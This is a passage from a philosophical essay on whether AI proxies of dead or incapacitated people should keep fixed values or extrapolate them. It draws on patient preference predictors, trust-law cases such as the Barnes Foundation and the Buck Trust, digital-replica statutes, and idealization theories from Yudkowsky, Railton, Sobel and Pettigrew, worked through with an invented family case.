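Earp and colleagues now say that a P4 should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen another. On this view, if she refused injections only because she had a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold an intravenous drug after she loses capacity. This seems humane, but it leaves developers to decide which of her choices express her values. It also makes accuracy harder to measure, because a P4's prediction could contradict her answer on a questionnaire and still count as correct.

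Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) adds nothing useful. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, relatives and doctors should read it themselves, because training removes the date, the audience and whether she was joking. If the records contain none, the model will rely on patterns from other people and present the result as her preference. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the records and show the patient's own words with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

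This amounts to a quoting policy for medicine, and it would make mistakes easier to trace. But the dilemma leaves out evidence that bears on a decision without settling it. A patient's emails might show that she took great risks for small pleasures and visited a paralyzed friend every week, and someone would still have to infer whether she would accept a ventilator. Marchegiani leaves that inference to the relatives and doctors, who have a poor record of predicting patients' choices. Showing them the passages along with a separate, clearly labeled prediction might work better than showing them either alone.

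Records can also mislead differently for different groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such orders could wrongly predict that a patient who distrusts the hospital wants every possible treatment.

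Families may not want a predictor to make the final decision, even if it is accurate. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they had decided by the patient's best interests and wouldn't use one. Patients may put less weight on family involvement. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still gave it priority after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

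A P4 may be most useful before the patient loses capacity. It could draft an advance directive from her records for her to correct and sign. If she read it carefully, her signature would make the predictions her own decisions. Wilma's developers could likewise have had her review the proxy's answers to hard questions while she was alive. They could have asked whose privacy she meant and whether a relative's wishes should override hers, though they couldn't have asked about the 2049 implant.

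### When the earlier self has no successor

Dresser's main objection to Dworkin doesn't apply when the person represented is dead, as Wilma is, because enforcing her old values can't take away anything she now enjoys. In this respect she resembles a permanently unconscious patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that directives and substituted judgment were first developed in law for such patients, who can't have present interests that conflict with their earlier ones.

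But death also removes much of the reason to enforce the old values.

| | Can competently revoke the earlier wish | Can enjoy or suffer | Has a life still to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's nobleman in later life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Margo | No, according to Dworkin | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently unconscious patient | No | No | Yes |
| Dead representee | No | No | No |

Dworkin defends directives because they let people control the character of their whole lives, including the end. The trustees' actions in 2056 aren't part of Wilma's life, so this argument gives them little reason to obey her. Her critical interests may still count, like the sailor's interest in his boat. She wanted her family to live in their own homes, and the trustees could pursue that for her sake. Someone who accepts Dresser's point that decisions can affect only the present and future would deny that these interests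 still count. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honoring only the desires currently attributable to a person, and it is hard to see what desires could be attributed to Wilma after her death.

The comparison slightly favors fixed values over extrapolated ones. Margo's new pleasures count against her directive because she has them. An extrapolating proxy might predict that Wilma would have grown more relaxed about privacy, but nobody holds that attitude, so ignoring it frustrates no one. So the case for listening to a patient with dementia doesn't support updating a dead person's values. A better reason to update would be that Wilma had asked for it, or that her old values were harming the living.

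Mistakes are also easier to notice when the patient is alive. If doctors withhold something Margo wants, she may cry or resist, and they can reconsider. Wilma's trustees get no such signal from her, although they may get one from Anton.

Anton is the living patient, and the arguments for directives give his mother, Wilma, no authority over his care. Precedent autonomy lets the Jehovah's Witness refuse blood for himself, but not for his grown son. Wilma has at most a claim over how the trustees spend her money, so they should first ask whether Anton left a directive of his own, and then what he seems to enjoy or fear now. If he is happy for a nurse to see his recordings, a proxy that scores their exposure at −30 is judging a risk to his privacy by Wilma's values.

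## How courts treat a dead donor's instructions

Judges have long had to decide how far donors can control their money after they die. In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the founder, called the settlor, directed. When conditions have changed since the settlor's time, someone may ask a judge to change the terms. Under the usual legal tests, judges keep the settlor's purpose fixed and don't have to estimate how the settlor's values would have changed. The parties argue about which instructions are part of that purpose and which were only a way of achieving it.

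### How long the dead can control property

The traditional time limit for private trusts is the rule against perpetuities. A gift in trust is valid only if it is certain to either go to a definite person or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. Money for "the first of my descendants to become a doctor" breaks the rule, because that doctor might not appear for 200 years.

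The rule still allows a lot of control. Suppose Wilma's youngest grandchild is five when she dies in 2041 and lives to 90. Gifts that depend on that grandchild's lifetime could remain unsettled until 2147, 106 years after Wilma's death. Many American states have extended or abolished the limit.

Charitable trusts are exempt and can last forever. Courts therefore need ways to revise them, and the two main ones are cy-près and deviation.

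### Changing the purpose or only the means

Cy-près, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a new purpose. Under the traditional test, as Dale (1987) describes it in *The Buck Trust*, the original purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor must have had a more general intention to give to charity. According to *Beyond Donor Intent*, if the trustee can't prove that general intention, the trust fails and the money usually goes to the donor's estate. Heirs therefore have a reason to argue that the donor cared only about the original plan.

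Some states have broadened the grounds on which a court can change a donor's purpose. Under the Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres*, a court can also do so when the purpose becomes wasteful, and the property doesn't normally return to the donor's heirs. The New Hampshire General Court's *Creation, Validity, Modification, and Termination of Trust* adds purposes that have become obsolete, ineffective or prejudicial to the public interest. Including public harm is a large step, since a purpose can harm the public and still be exactly what the donor wanted. But *Restricted Charitable Gifts* notes that, in general, a charity may not be able to switch purposes just because it thinks another would be more efficient or do more good.

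Under the doctrine of deviation, a court keeps a trust's purpose but changes the instructions for carrying it out. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Barnes Foundation* (1996) allows this only for administrative terms, and only after a change that the settlor didn't and couldn't foresee. Obeying the old terms must also threaten the settlor's main objectives, not just be inconvenient. One of the court's examples is a 1933 trust that left $150,000 to build a tuberculosis hospital in Arizona. By 1987 the money would have paid for the equivalent of one bed, and most patients no longer stayed in hospital. A court let the hospital spend the money on existing facilities for tuberculosis patients.

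Trustees usually make these requests. The state's attorney general can take part on behalf of the public, and so can people with a special interest in the trust, but ordinary citizens generally can't.

Wilma's family fund isn't a charity, so cy-près wouldn't apply to it. Wyoming's rule for trusts in general would suit her case better. It lets a court modify a trust when circumstances arise that the settlor didn't anticipate, following the settlor's "probable intention" as far as practicable (FindLaw's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances*). This resembles a fixed-values policy, as does substituted judgment for patients.

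### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and bought modern art when many people still thought it grotesque. In 1922 he created a foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to teach his method of looking at art. According to Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, the foundation's terms closed the collection at his death in 1951, required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places they are", and banned loans, sales and society parties.

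By 2002 the foundation was short of money. Barnes's investment restrictions and years of lawsuits had depleted much of the endowment, and zoning rules limited the number of visitors. Three other foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to central Philadelphia and its board grew from five trustees to fifteen. The trustees asked the court for permission.

Judge Stanley Ott took Barnes's purpose, "to promote the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts", from the founding charter. He quoted these words on the first page of his January 2004 opinion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*. In Barnes's bylaws, the same sentence goes on to provide for a gallery in Lower Merion "for this purpose". That wording suggests the township was a means to that purpose, although Barnes may have cared about it for its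 own sake.

Ott allowed the larger board as an administrative change but wasn't yet convinced that the gallery had to move. He wanted proof that moving was the "least drastic deviation" that would stabilize the foundation, and told it to find out whether selling land and art that wasn't on display could raise $50 million. Museums usually consider it unethical to sell art to pay their bills, but Ott wrote that this objection might "have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes" (Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*). In December he concluded that the foundation probably couldn't survive on sales alone and approved the move (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery*, 2004). The new building would recreate the old gallery so the paintings could keep their arrangement.

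Pennsylvania precedent required Ott to determine what the settlor "would have done when faced with conditions which were unanticipated". Goldman agrees that this was the right question but thinks nobody could answer it. Barnes had spent much of his life fighting Philadelphia's elite, who were now leading the rescue, but he had also provided that if the trust became impossible to run, the collection should go to an institution in "Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". Ott's final opinion dealt mainly with the foundation's finances and cited almost no law. In practice, he looked for the smallest change that would preserve Barnes's purpose, and he didn't base the decision on whether Barnes might have made peace with his enemies had he lived to 132.

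The offer also helped create the need to move. Goldman thinks that if the money had come without conditions, the trustees probably wouldn't have asked to move, and a court would almost certainly have refused if they had. A technology company could create the same kind of need by offering to keep a bankrupt developer's proxies running only if their values were updated.

Nobody with full legal standing opposed the trustees. Judge Ott complained that the attorney general's office "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation". Some students could advise the court but could not appeal. In 2008 Ott ruled that neither a citizens' group nor the county government had standing to reopen the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move*).

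The terms have kept changing. Barnes had banned all loans, but in 1992 a court allowed a single tour to pay for renovations. In 2023 another ruling let the foundation lend some works and temporarily move others within the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023). A judge approved each change, so it wasn't drift, but a series of approved exceptions can still take a foundation far from its founder's instructions.

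### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, from 1935 until she died in 1975. All five of her wills restricted her charitable money to Marin. The last left it for the needy there and for "other non-profit charitable, religious or educational purposes in that county".

Most of the money was in oil company shares. Her estate's tax deduction valued them at $11.7 million, but Shell bought them in 1979 for about $253 million. Marin was the second-richest county in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, was soon spending three times as much in Marin as in all the other Bay Area counties combined, according to its account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*. Marin had 7% of the area's population, so this was about 40 times as much per resident.

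The foundation had a "variance power" that let it change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. Four committee members voted to widen the gift, two voted against and one abstained, so in 1984 the foundation asked a court to apply cy-près. It argued that spending everything in Marin was impracticable and inefficient when neighboring counties needed the money more, and that Buck wouldn't have restricted the gift to Marin if she had known how much it would be worth. It didn't claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs (Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*).

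John Simon, a Yale professor, called this "posthumous surprise". Foundations with more money usually serve a wider area, and he doubted that Buck would have wanted to be the one exception. Her lawyer and neighbor, John Cook, who had been the main drafter of her will, insisted that she would have wanted the restriction whatever the amount. He also said that she and her husband had thought the shares were worth much more than their market price. (Cook was a trustee himself and opposed the foundation in court.)

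Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation gave up after nearly six months of trial, but some of its allies continued, so Thompson still had to rule. In August 1986 he refused to apply cy-près, finding that Buck had intended the trust for Marin "irrespective of its value". He therefore considered what she would have wanted if she had known the later facts, but he relied on her intentions when she signed the will, not on what she might have wanted after living another 11 years. The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that the new foundation, which took over in 1987, has since directed more than $1 billion to people in need.

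Dale notes that Buck clearly had the general charitable intention that cy-près requires, because her will provided for other charities if the Marin purposes failed. But a lawyer had added that provision to protect the tax deduction. A proxy model made from a person's papers could easily treat a lawyer's standard wording as the person's own conviction.

### Where a purpose ends

The founding documents named both Barnes's township and Buck's county as places where the money should be used. Judge Ott treated the township as a detail that could change, while Judge Thompson treated the county as part of the gift. The legal tests differed, but both results depended on how broadly the judge described the donor's purpose. If Thompson had described Buck's purpose as "helping the needy", Marin County would also have seemed like a detail that could change.

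Barnes's foundation had too little money to keep running as he wanted, while Buck's had plenty. Both doctrines are better suited to rescuing a failing plan than to improving one that works. This protects donors from trustees who prefer other causes, but it also lets a gift keep doing much less good than it could.

Wilma wanted everyone in the family to live in their own home and run their own affairs. If her purpose was independence, the fund could pay for Anton to live in a good care home where he made his own decisions, but not if living at home was part of the purpose. A judge would hear arguments about what her purpose was and publish reasons for the decision, whereas a developer might settle the question with one line in Wilma's profile.

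### Arguments for and against the dead hand

The case for following a donor's terms starts with autonomy. People make plans that reach beyond their lives, and those plans would mean less if others could ignore them afterward. Epicurus argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist once it comes, which suggests that a broken promise can't harm the dead either. The philosopher George Pitcher replied that the harm is to the person as they were when alive. On this view, if the trustees betray Wilma's wishes in 2056, she was already unlucky in 2026, because she was working toward something that would fail. Pitcher's argument gives her wishes some weight, but it doesn't show that they should outweigh Anton's needs.

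Another argument is that people will give less if courts rewrite their gifts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005) warned that the Barnes ruling could affect how donors protect their intentions. Dale knew of no data on whether looser rules deter giving, and suggested looking at Britain, which greatly widened cy-près in 1960. But charities seem to take the risk seriously. Three months after the Buck ruling, an advertisement for community foundations promised that a gift would live on, "always carrying out the purpose you originally established". It didn't mention that such foundations usually have variance powers. With a proxy, the risk is that people will be less candid. Wilma might have said less about her family in the interviews if she had expected strangers to revise her values later.

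The main argument against control by the dead is that they can't foresee what will happen. Barnes left his foundation more than $62 million in early-2000s dollars, and he probably thought this would support it forever. His investment restrictions, which a living founder could have lifted, helped use up the money.

The living also have a claim on a charity, because they pay part of its cost through tax breaks. Pennsylvania's highest court relied on this in 1960 when it ruled that a tax-exempt foundation couldn't keep the public out of Barnes's gallery. Thomas Jefferson wrote more broadly in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that each generation may use it but not restrict how later ones use it.

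The case for following a dead donor's instructions weakens over time. Wilma may care a great deal about what happens to her children, but she would hardly have given less in 2026 because of what trustees might do in 2150. With each decade, her instructions apply to conditions she was less able to foresee, and more of the people they affect will never have known her. The rule against perpetuities therefore seems a better model for a proxy than the charitable exception, because it gives the dead strong control for roughly a lifetime and then ends it.

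### What the law says about digital replicas

Lawmakers have begun to regulate realistic digital copies of dead people, but have focused on voices and faces. The table compares the statutes of two American states with a Danish proposal.

| | New York | California | Denmark (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Performers | People whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value | Anyone |
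| Who can consent after death | Whoever received the rights; without a will, heirs holding at least 51% | Whoever received the rights; otherwise, relatives holding more than half | The section names only the person imitated |
| Duration after death | 40 years | 70 years | 50 years |

New York widened its definition of a digital replica in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). In California, someone who uses a replica in a film or sound recording without the required consent can owe at least $10,000. Both states make exceptions for uses such as news, satire and some biographical works. Counsel Stack publishes both states' statutes, New York's under the title *Right of publicity*.

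The Danish proposal in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) would bar people from making realistic imitations of someone's physical characteristics available to the general public without that person's consent. It was still a draft on June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). In Tennessee, the post-mortem right of publicity initially lasts 10 years, but it can last forever if someone keeps using the dead person's persona commercially, according to Fish & Richardson's *New York Passes Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*.

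The New York and California statutes and the proposed Danish section don't address a replica whose views change. The two state statutes mention alteration only when someone has "materially altered" the fundamental character of a real performance or appearance. Once the required consent has been given, neither statute requires the replica to keep the dead person's opinions. If a singer died in either state without a will and left three children equal shares, two of them could license a replica that praised a politician she had hated, even over the third's objection.

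These laws would give Wilma little protection. She wasn't a performer, and her name probably has no commercial value. The Danish proposal would cover her, but not against a proxy that only her trustees can use. A proxy that answers in text might not count as a replica, since it has neither her voice nor her face. For someone like her, the developer's contract probably matters more than these laws, much as a griefbot company's terms matter more for griefbots.

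### Who would be the trustee of a proxy

Trustees must follow a trust's terms, which a court can revise, whereas a proxy's developer can change it at any time and may owe the dead person no comparable duty. New York and California let people leave the rights to their likeness in a trust, so a performer could appoint trustees for a replica and tell them whether its values may change. Wilma could do something similar by having her fund own the proxy and the original interviews, and having the trustees contract with the developer. Under Hu and Long's design, which shuts out courts, nobody could correct even an obvious mistake in the instructions.

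The Barnes case suggests that a proxy also needs someone whose job is to oppose changes. An attorney general normally has no such role in a private family trust. Wilma's relatives could object, but they have interests of their own, and Anton wants the implant. She could name an independent person to argue for her recorded wishes whenever the trustees proposed to change the proxy's values. That person would need a small budget and access to the interviews. The Buck litigation took two and a half years and cost the trust more than $12 million in legal fees, so going to court over every update would not be feasible.

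Trustees might also want to use a proxy as evidence. In 2004, for example, the Barnes trustees could have asked an AI version of Barnes whether he approved of the move. Goldman warns that courts may already presume that trustees speak for the dead person, even when the trustees never met him and have plans of their own. A proxy built by a developer the trustees had chosen would make that presumption more persuasive, but not necessarily more accurate. A judge would do better to have both sides question the proxy and to compare its answers with Barnes's letters.

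The distinction between purposes and administrative terms would be useful for proxies but harder to apply. In the invented case of Wilma, the 2053 upgrade in effect halved the weight her proxy gave to privacy, though trustees would naturally treat a new language model as an administrative matter, like moving an office. Barnes's opponents could read his indenture and see which words the trustees wanted to change, but Wilma's trustees would have to ask both models the same questions before they could tell whether the upgrade was administrative.

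## Working out what a person would have come to value

Doctors and courts mostly apply a person's old values to new facts, without estimating how those values would have changed. An extrapolating proxy has to make that estimate, and "what she would have wanted" can mean either what the representee would actually have come to value if she had gone on living, or what she would have endorsed if she had known more and thought longer.

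### Forecast and idealization

A forecast of a person's values includes changes from every cause, such as an illness, a persuasive friend or a frightening phone call, while an idealization keeps only the changes the person would endorse.

Suppose Wilma's diaries show that she usually gave way to the people around her. She mocked mobile phones until her bridge club bought them, then got one within a month. By 2056 most people let device makers record them in return for a discount. A forecast therefore predicts that Wilma would do the same, and lowers her weight on exposure from 30 to 15. But the diaries also show that she despised her habit of giving way, and that she became stricter whenever she read about a company misusing recordings. If her values are instead idealized by supposing that she had read thirty years of such news and had no wish to fit in, the weight rises from 30 to 40.

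The 2049 implant has a 50% chance of exposure. Under the forecast, paying is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15, or +2.5. Under the idealization, it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 40, or −10. Although both are based on the same diaries, the trustees should pay according to the forecast but not according to the idealization.

One advantage of forecasts is that researchers can test the method on old panel surveys, which include people's later answers. But hardly anyone would want a complete forecast. Wilma would have been 98 in 2056, so a complete forecast would include a fair chance of dementia, and the most accurate proxy might be confused. Because she died in 2041, someone also has to decide which illness to assume she never had and how healthy she would have been without it. Developers would surely leave out the dementia, but they would then be choosing which changes count, which makes the forecast partly an idealization.

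Developers cannot check an idealization against the person's later answers, even if the person is alive, because nobody ever becomes fully informed. They can only argue that they chose the right improvements.

### Fred and the boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known account of idealizing someone's wishes for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed it for a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity, but he explains it with one man, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A hasn't really helped him.

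This is persuasive, but it doesn't support changing anyone's values. Only Fred's belief about the boxes was wrong, so a proxy with fixed values and the right information would also pick box B. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, although Fred wants it now. Here the extrapolation does change what Fred wants, and the justification is Fred's own wish to be a person who doesn't hate.

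The full proposal asks what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". The last condition keeps some social influence. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate how someone would decide alone in a padded cell, though he would let the process leave out influences not worth having. Wilma's bridge club would therefore still have some influence on the result. The developers would have to distinguish the friends who convinced her from the friends she copied, and a diary may not contain enough information to do that.

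Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when a person would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument to accept one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

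Yudkowsky thinks people should stop extrapolating a friend's values at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should treat his answer as final. Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence extrapolate further, but he imagines one that might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. Wilma's proxy has only some interviews and diaries, so the rule for friends seems right for it. However, Wilma can't say that she still disagrees. A model can simulate her protest, but an error in its picture of her would affect the protest too.

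He also suggests trusting a distant extrapolation much more as a reason not to do something than as a reason to do it. For the family fund, the cautious answer isn't obvious. Refusing to pay protects Anton's memories from exposure, but he may lose his home as a result. To apply this advice, the trustees could look for the choice that is easier to undo, such as renting an implant that a surgeon can remove.

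When spread and muddle get too high, Yudkowsky's machine leaves the problem pending or shuts down instead of guessing. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he adds that if a person's extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep the options open. A proxy that reported "her record doesn't settle this" would be following the same advice. It might have to do so often, because Yudkowsky thinks some wishes of a whole population may be much more predictable than those of one individual.

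### The ideal advisor

Philosophers had been working on a similar idea for more than a century. They wanted to explain what is good for a person in terms of what that person wants, but people often want things that turn out badly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

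In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposes consulting an improved version of the person. This version, A+, is an ordinary individual, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and faultless reasoning. Railton defines what is good for A as what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, though Lonnie finds them distasteful.

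The indirect wording matters because A+, the fully informed self, has different needs from A. An essay on LessWrong co-written by crazy88 describes someone who wants to see a movie. She should look up the session times, but her fully informed self doesn't want to because she already knows them. A developer who asked what an idealized Wilma wants for herself could be misled in the same way, since someone who knew everything might find privacy pointless. The trustees need to know what the idealized Wilma would want people in their position to do.

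Railton's theory also addresses a narrower question than the trustees', namely what is good for Lonnie. Wilma is dead, and the trustees want to know how to spend money on her son, so they can use at most the theory's method of correcting someone's wishes.

### Too many advisors

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is "unworkable". One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes through life, so there isn't a single self to idealize. Idealizing Wilma at 45, 68 and 83 would produce three different advisors. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their conflicting advice.

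The essay that crazy88 co-wrote responds by proposing a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Developers would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. This gives the developers a procedure, but the result still depends on its rules. Suppose five versions of Wilma weight exposure at 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40. Paying for the 2049 implant is worthwhile if the weight is below 20, so three of the five would vote to pay for it. But a proxy that used the average weight, which is 22, would refuse. Trading could change the result again, since the version at 40 would give up a lot on other questions to win this one.

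How members are chosen also matters. According to the essay, if most of the simulated paths drove Wilma mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

The essay's more general defense is that Yudkowsky's proposal serves a different purpose from Railton's. Railton's theory defines what is good for someone, so it has to give a clear answer in every case. Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for finding out what someone values, so it only has to be accurate enough to use. This defense seems right when the advisors mostly agree. When they don't, it isn't clear that there is a fact about "what Wilma would have valued" for the method to approximate.

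### The order of experiences

Another objection concerns how the advisor becomes informed. Sobel argues that some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and that living one can spoil a person's ability to judge another. If the advisor tries them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. Sobel therefore considers wiping the advisor's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But then the advisor recalls each life from a viewpoint very unlike the one it had while living it, and the shock might drive it insane.

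The philosopher Connie Rosati thinks no such advisor could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, illustrates it with two lives, one of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". Unlike two ice creams, each life requires a different sort of person to appreciate it. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

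Developers would face a small version of this problem in any simulated reflection. Suppose they let a simulated Wilma hear from two people, each of whom moves the weight she gives exposure halfway toward their own. One is a nurse who gives exposure no weight, and the other is a man whose recordings leaked and who gives it a weight of 40.

| Order | Start | After the first | After the second | 2049 implant |
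|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, then the man | 30 | 15 | 27.5 | −3.75, refuse |
| The man, then nurse | 30 | 35 | 17.5 | +1.25, pay |

Railton admits in a footnote that giving people the information needed to idealize their interests may disturb the interests being measured. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them.

Norlin's reply to Rosati seems the best one available. Rosati's argument works against an advisor who knows everything about every possible life, but not against one who knows only what the real person was capable of knowing. Wilma could understand where an implant sends its recordings without having lived as an obtuse person, and most of the trustees' questions are closer to that kind. Developers can also run the reflection in hundreds of different orders, which no philosopher's advisor could do. If nearly all of the runs end in the same advice,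 the order hardly matters, but if the advice is split, the proxy should report that.

### Whether she would listen

Rosati also asks why anyone should care what their ideal advisor wants. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand fully how this feels to them, but the woman herself may lack it. The advisor might then urge her to stop for reasons that mean nothing to her. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

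Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone with such an ideal. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking wastes time, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more than he does. A proxy of Giang that became a little more playful would be changing in the way he wanted. Most people's records probably contain a few wishes like this, which are much better evidence for extrapolating their values than the average opinions of people the same age.

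*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) offers a useful limit for the remaining cases. Suppose a person's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self now wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to. Shemmer's rule is that the advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, either to the person or to somebody they would have good reason to trust. Wilma could name her oldest friend. If her proxy relaxed its view of privacy, it would then need reasons the friend could accept on her behalf, and "people in the 2050s mind less" probably wouldn't be one.

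### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. People can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, so they can't properly assign it a value beforehand, however long they think about it. Pettigrew says he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he has watched friends' values change when they became parents.

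Wilma never had dementia and never met anyone with a memory implant, so a simulated Wilma couldn't discover how it feels to have a machine remember for her, however long she reflected on Wilma's interviews.

One reply, which Pettigrew discusses, is to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty and estimate it from other people's reports. Suppose that by 2056 many people like Wilma have lived with implants. About 70% stopped worrying and would weight exposure at 10, while 30% came to hate being recorded and would weight it at 60. The average weight is 25, which makes the 2049 implant worth −2.5. A proxy that adopted the most common reaction would calculate +5 and pay. So the method can work, provided the proxy includes the minority's weight in the average.

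Paul answers that someone who makes a life-changing choice from statistics about strangers is no longer choosing authentically. This has some force for a living person, but Wilma isn't choosing how to live, so her proxy can't make her life inauthentic. A similar complaint still applies to the proxy, because it presents the result as hers. If its new attitude to implants comes from a survey of users, it should tell the trustees about the survey. Paul also suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out who they will become, but this doesn't help Wilma's trustees, because she can no longer find out.

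### Averaging a person's selves

Pettigrew asks which values people should use to make a decision if their values will change. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should act on their beliefs and values, but the theory doesn't specify which point in their lives those values should come from. He proposes using a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value.

In one of his cases, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work. Conservation would suit her well because it leaves some room for self-direction, while police work would frustrate her. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplaces, and she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her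 now.

Invented numbers show how the averaging works. Her present self gives conservation 7 and the police 4. If she takes the conservation job, her later self will give it 7. If she joins the police, her later self will give that 8. Let w be the share of the decision that belongs to her present self:

Conservation: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Police: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

She should choose the police job if w, her present self's share of the weight, is below 0.25, and conservation if it is above. The arithmetic doesn't determine w, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to setting the weights.

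The calculation also assumes that a score of 7 reflects equally strong preferences in both selves. Both people's preferences and the strength of those preferences can change with age, and Pettigrew examines several ways to put different selves on one scale. One is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, which would give an apathetic Wilma at 83 as much influence as a passionate Wilma at 45.

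The method works differently after a death. Aneri's future selves count because they will exist and have to live with the job, but by 2056 Wilma is dead and has only past selves. Suppose she weighted exposure at 40 when she was 45, at 30 when she was 68, and at 18 after her stroke. The table compares an average of these three with one that also gives half the weight to a hypothetical Wilma who lived to 98.

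| Wilma's age | Weight on exposure | Share, real selves only | Share, with the imagined self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 10% | 5% |
| 68 | 30 | 30% | 15% |
| 83 | 18 | 60% | 30% |
| 98 (imagined) | 15 | 0% | 50% |
| Average weight | | 23.8 | 19.4 |
| 2049 implant | | −1.9, refuse | +0.3, pay |

The imagined self decides the matter, but its claim to do so is weak. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. That argument is about well-being rather than how to spend a dead woman's money, but the 98-year-old Wilma seems even further from having a stake, because she is imagined and never felt anything about any life.

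If she gets no share, the result still differs from an ordinary fixed-values proxy, which would use only the values Wilma held at the cutoff date. The average also includes her values at 45. This could be an improvement, because her last years were a small part of her life and a stroke may have shaped what she said in them. Someone, preferably Wilma, would still have to choose the shares.

Pettigrew also considers why past selves should count at all. One argument is that people who benefit from someone's sacrifice should give her preferences some weight. This applies fairly directly to Anton and the other relatives, who benefit from money that Wilma saved. It gives them a reason to respect the values she held while saving it, but not values she never came to hold.

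### Change that nobody went through

How a person's values change may matter as much as where they end up. The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by how far the person determines the change herself. For example, someone who studies music in the hope of learning to love it changes her values legitimately. The change would be illegitimate if a system brought it about by exploiting how easily her values can be shaped, even if she were pleased with them afterward.

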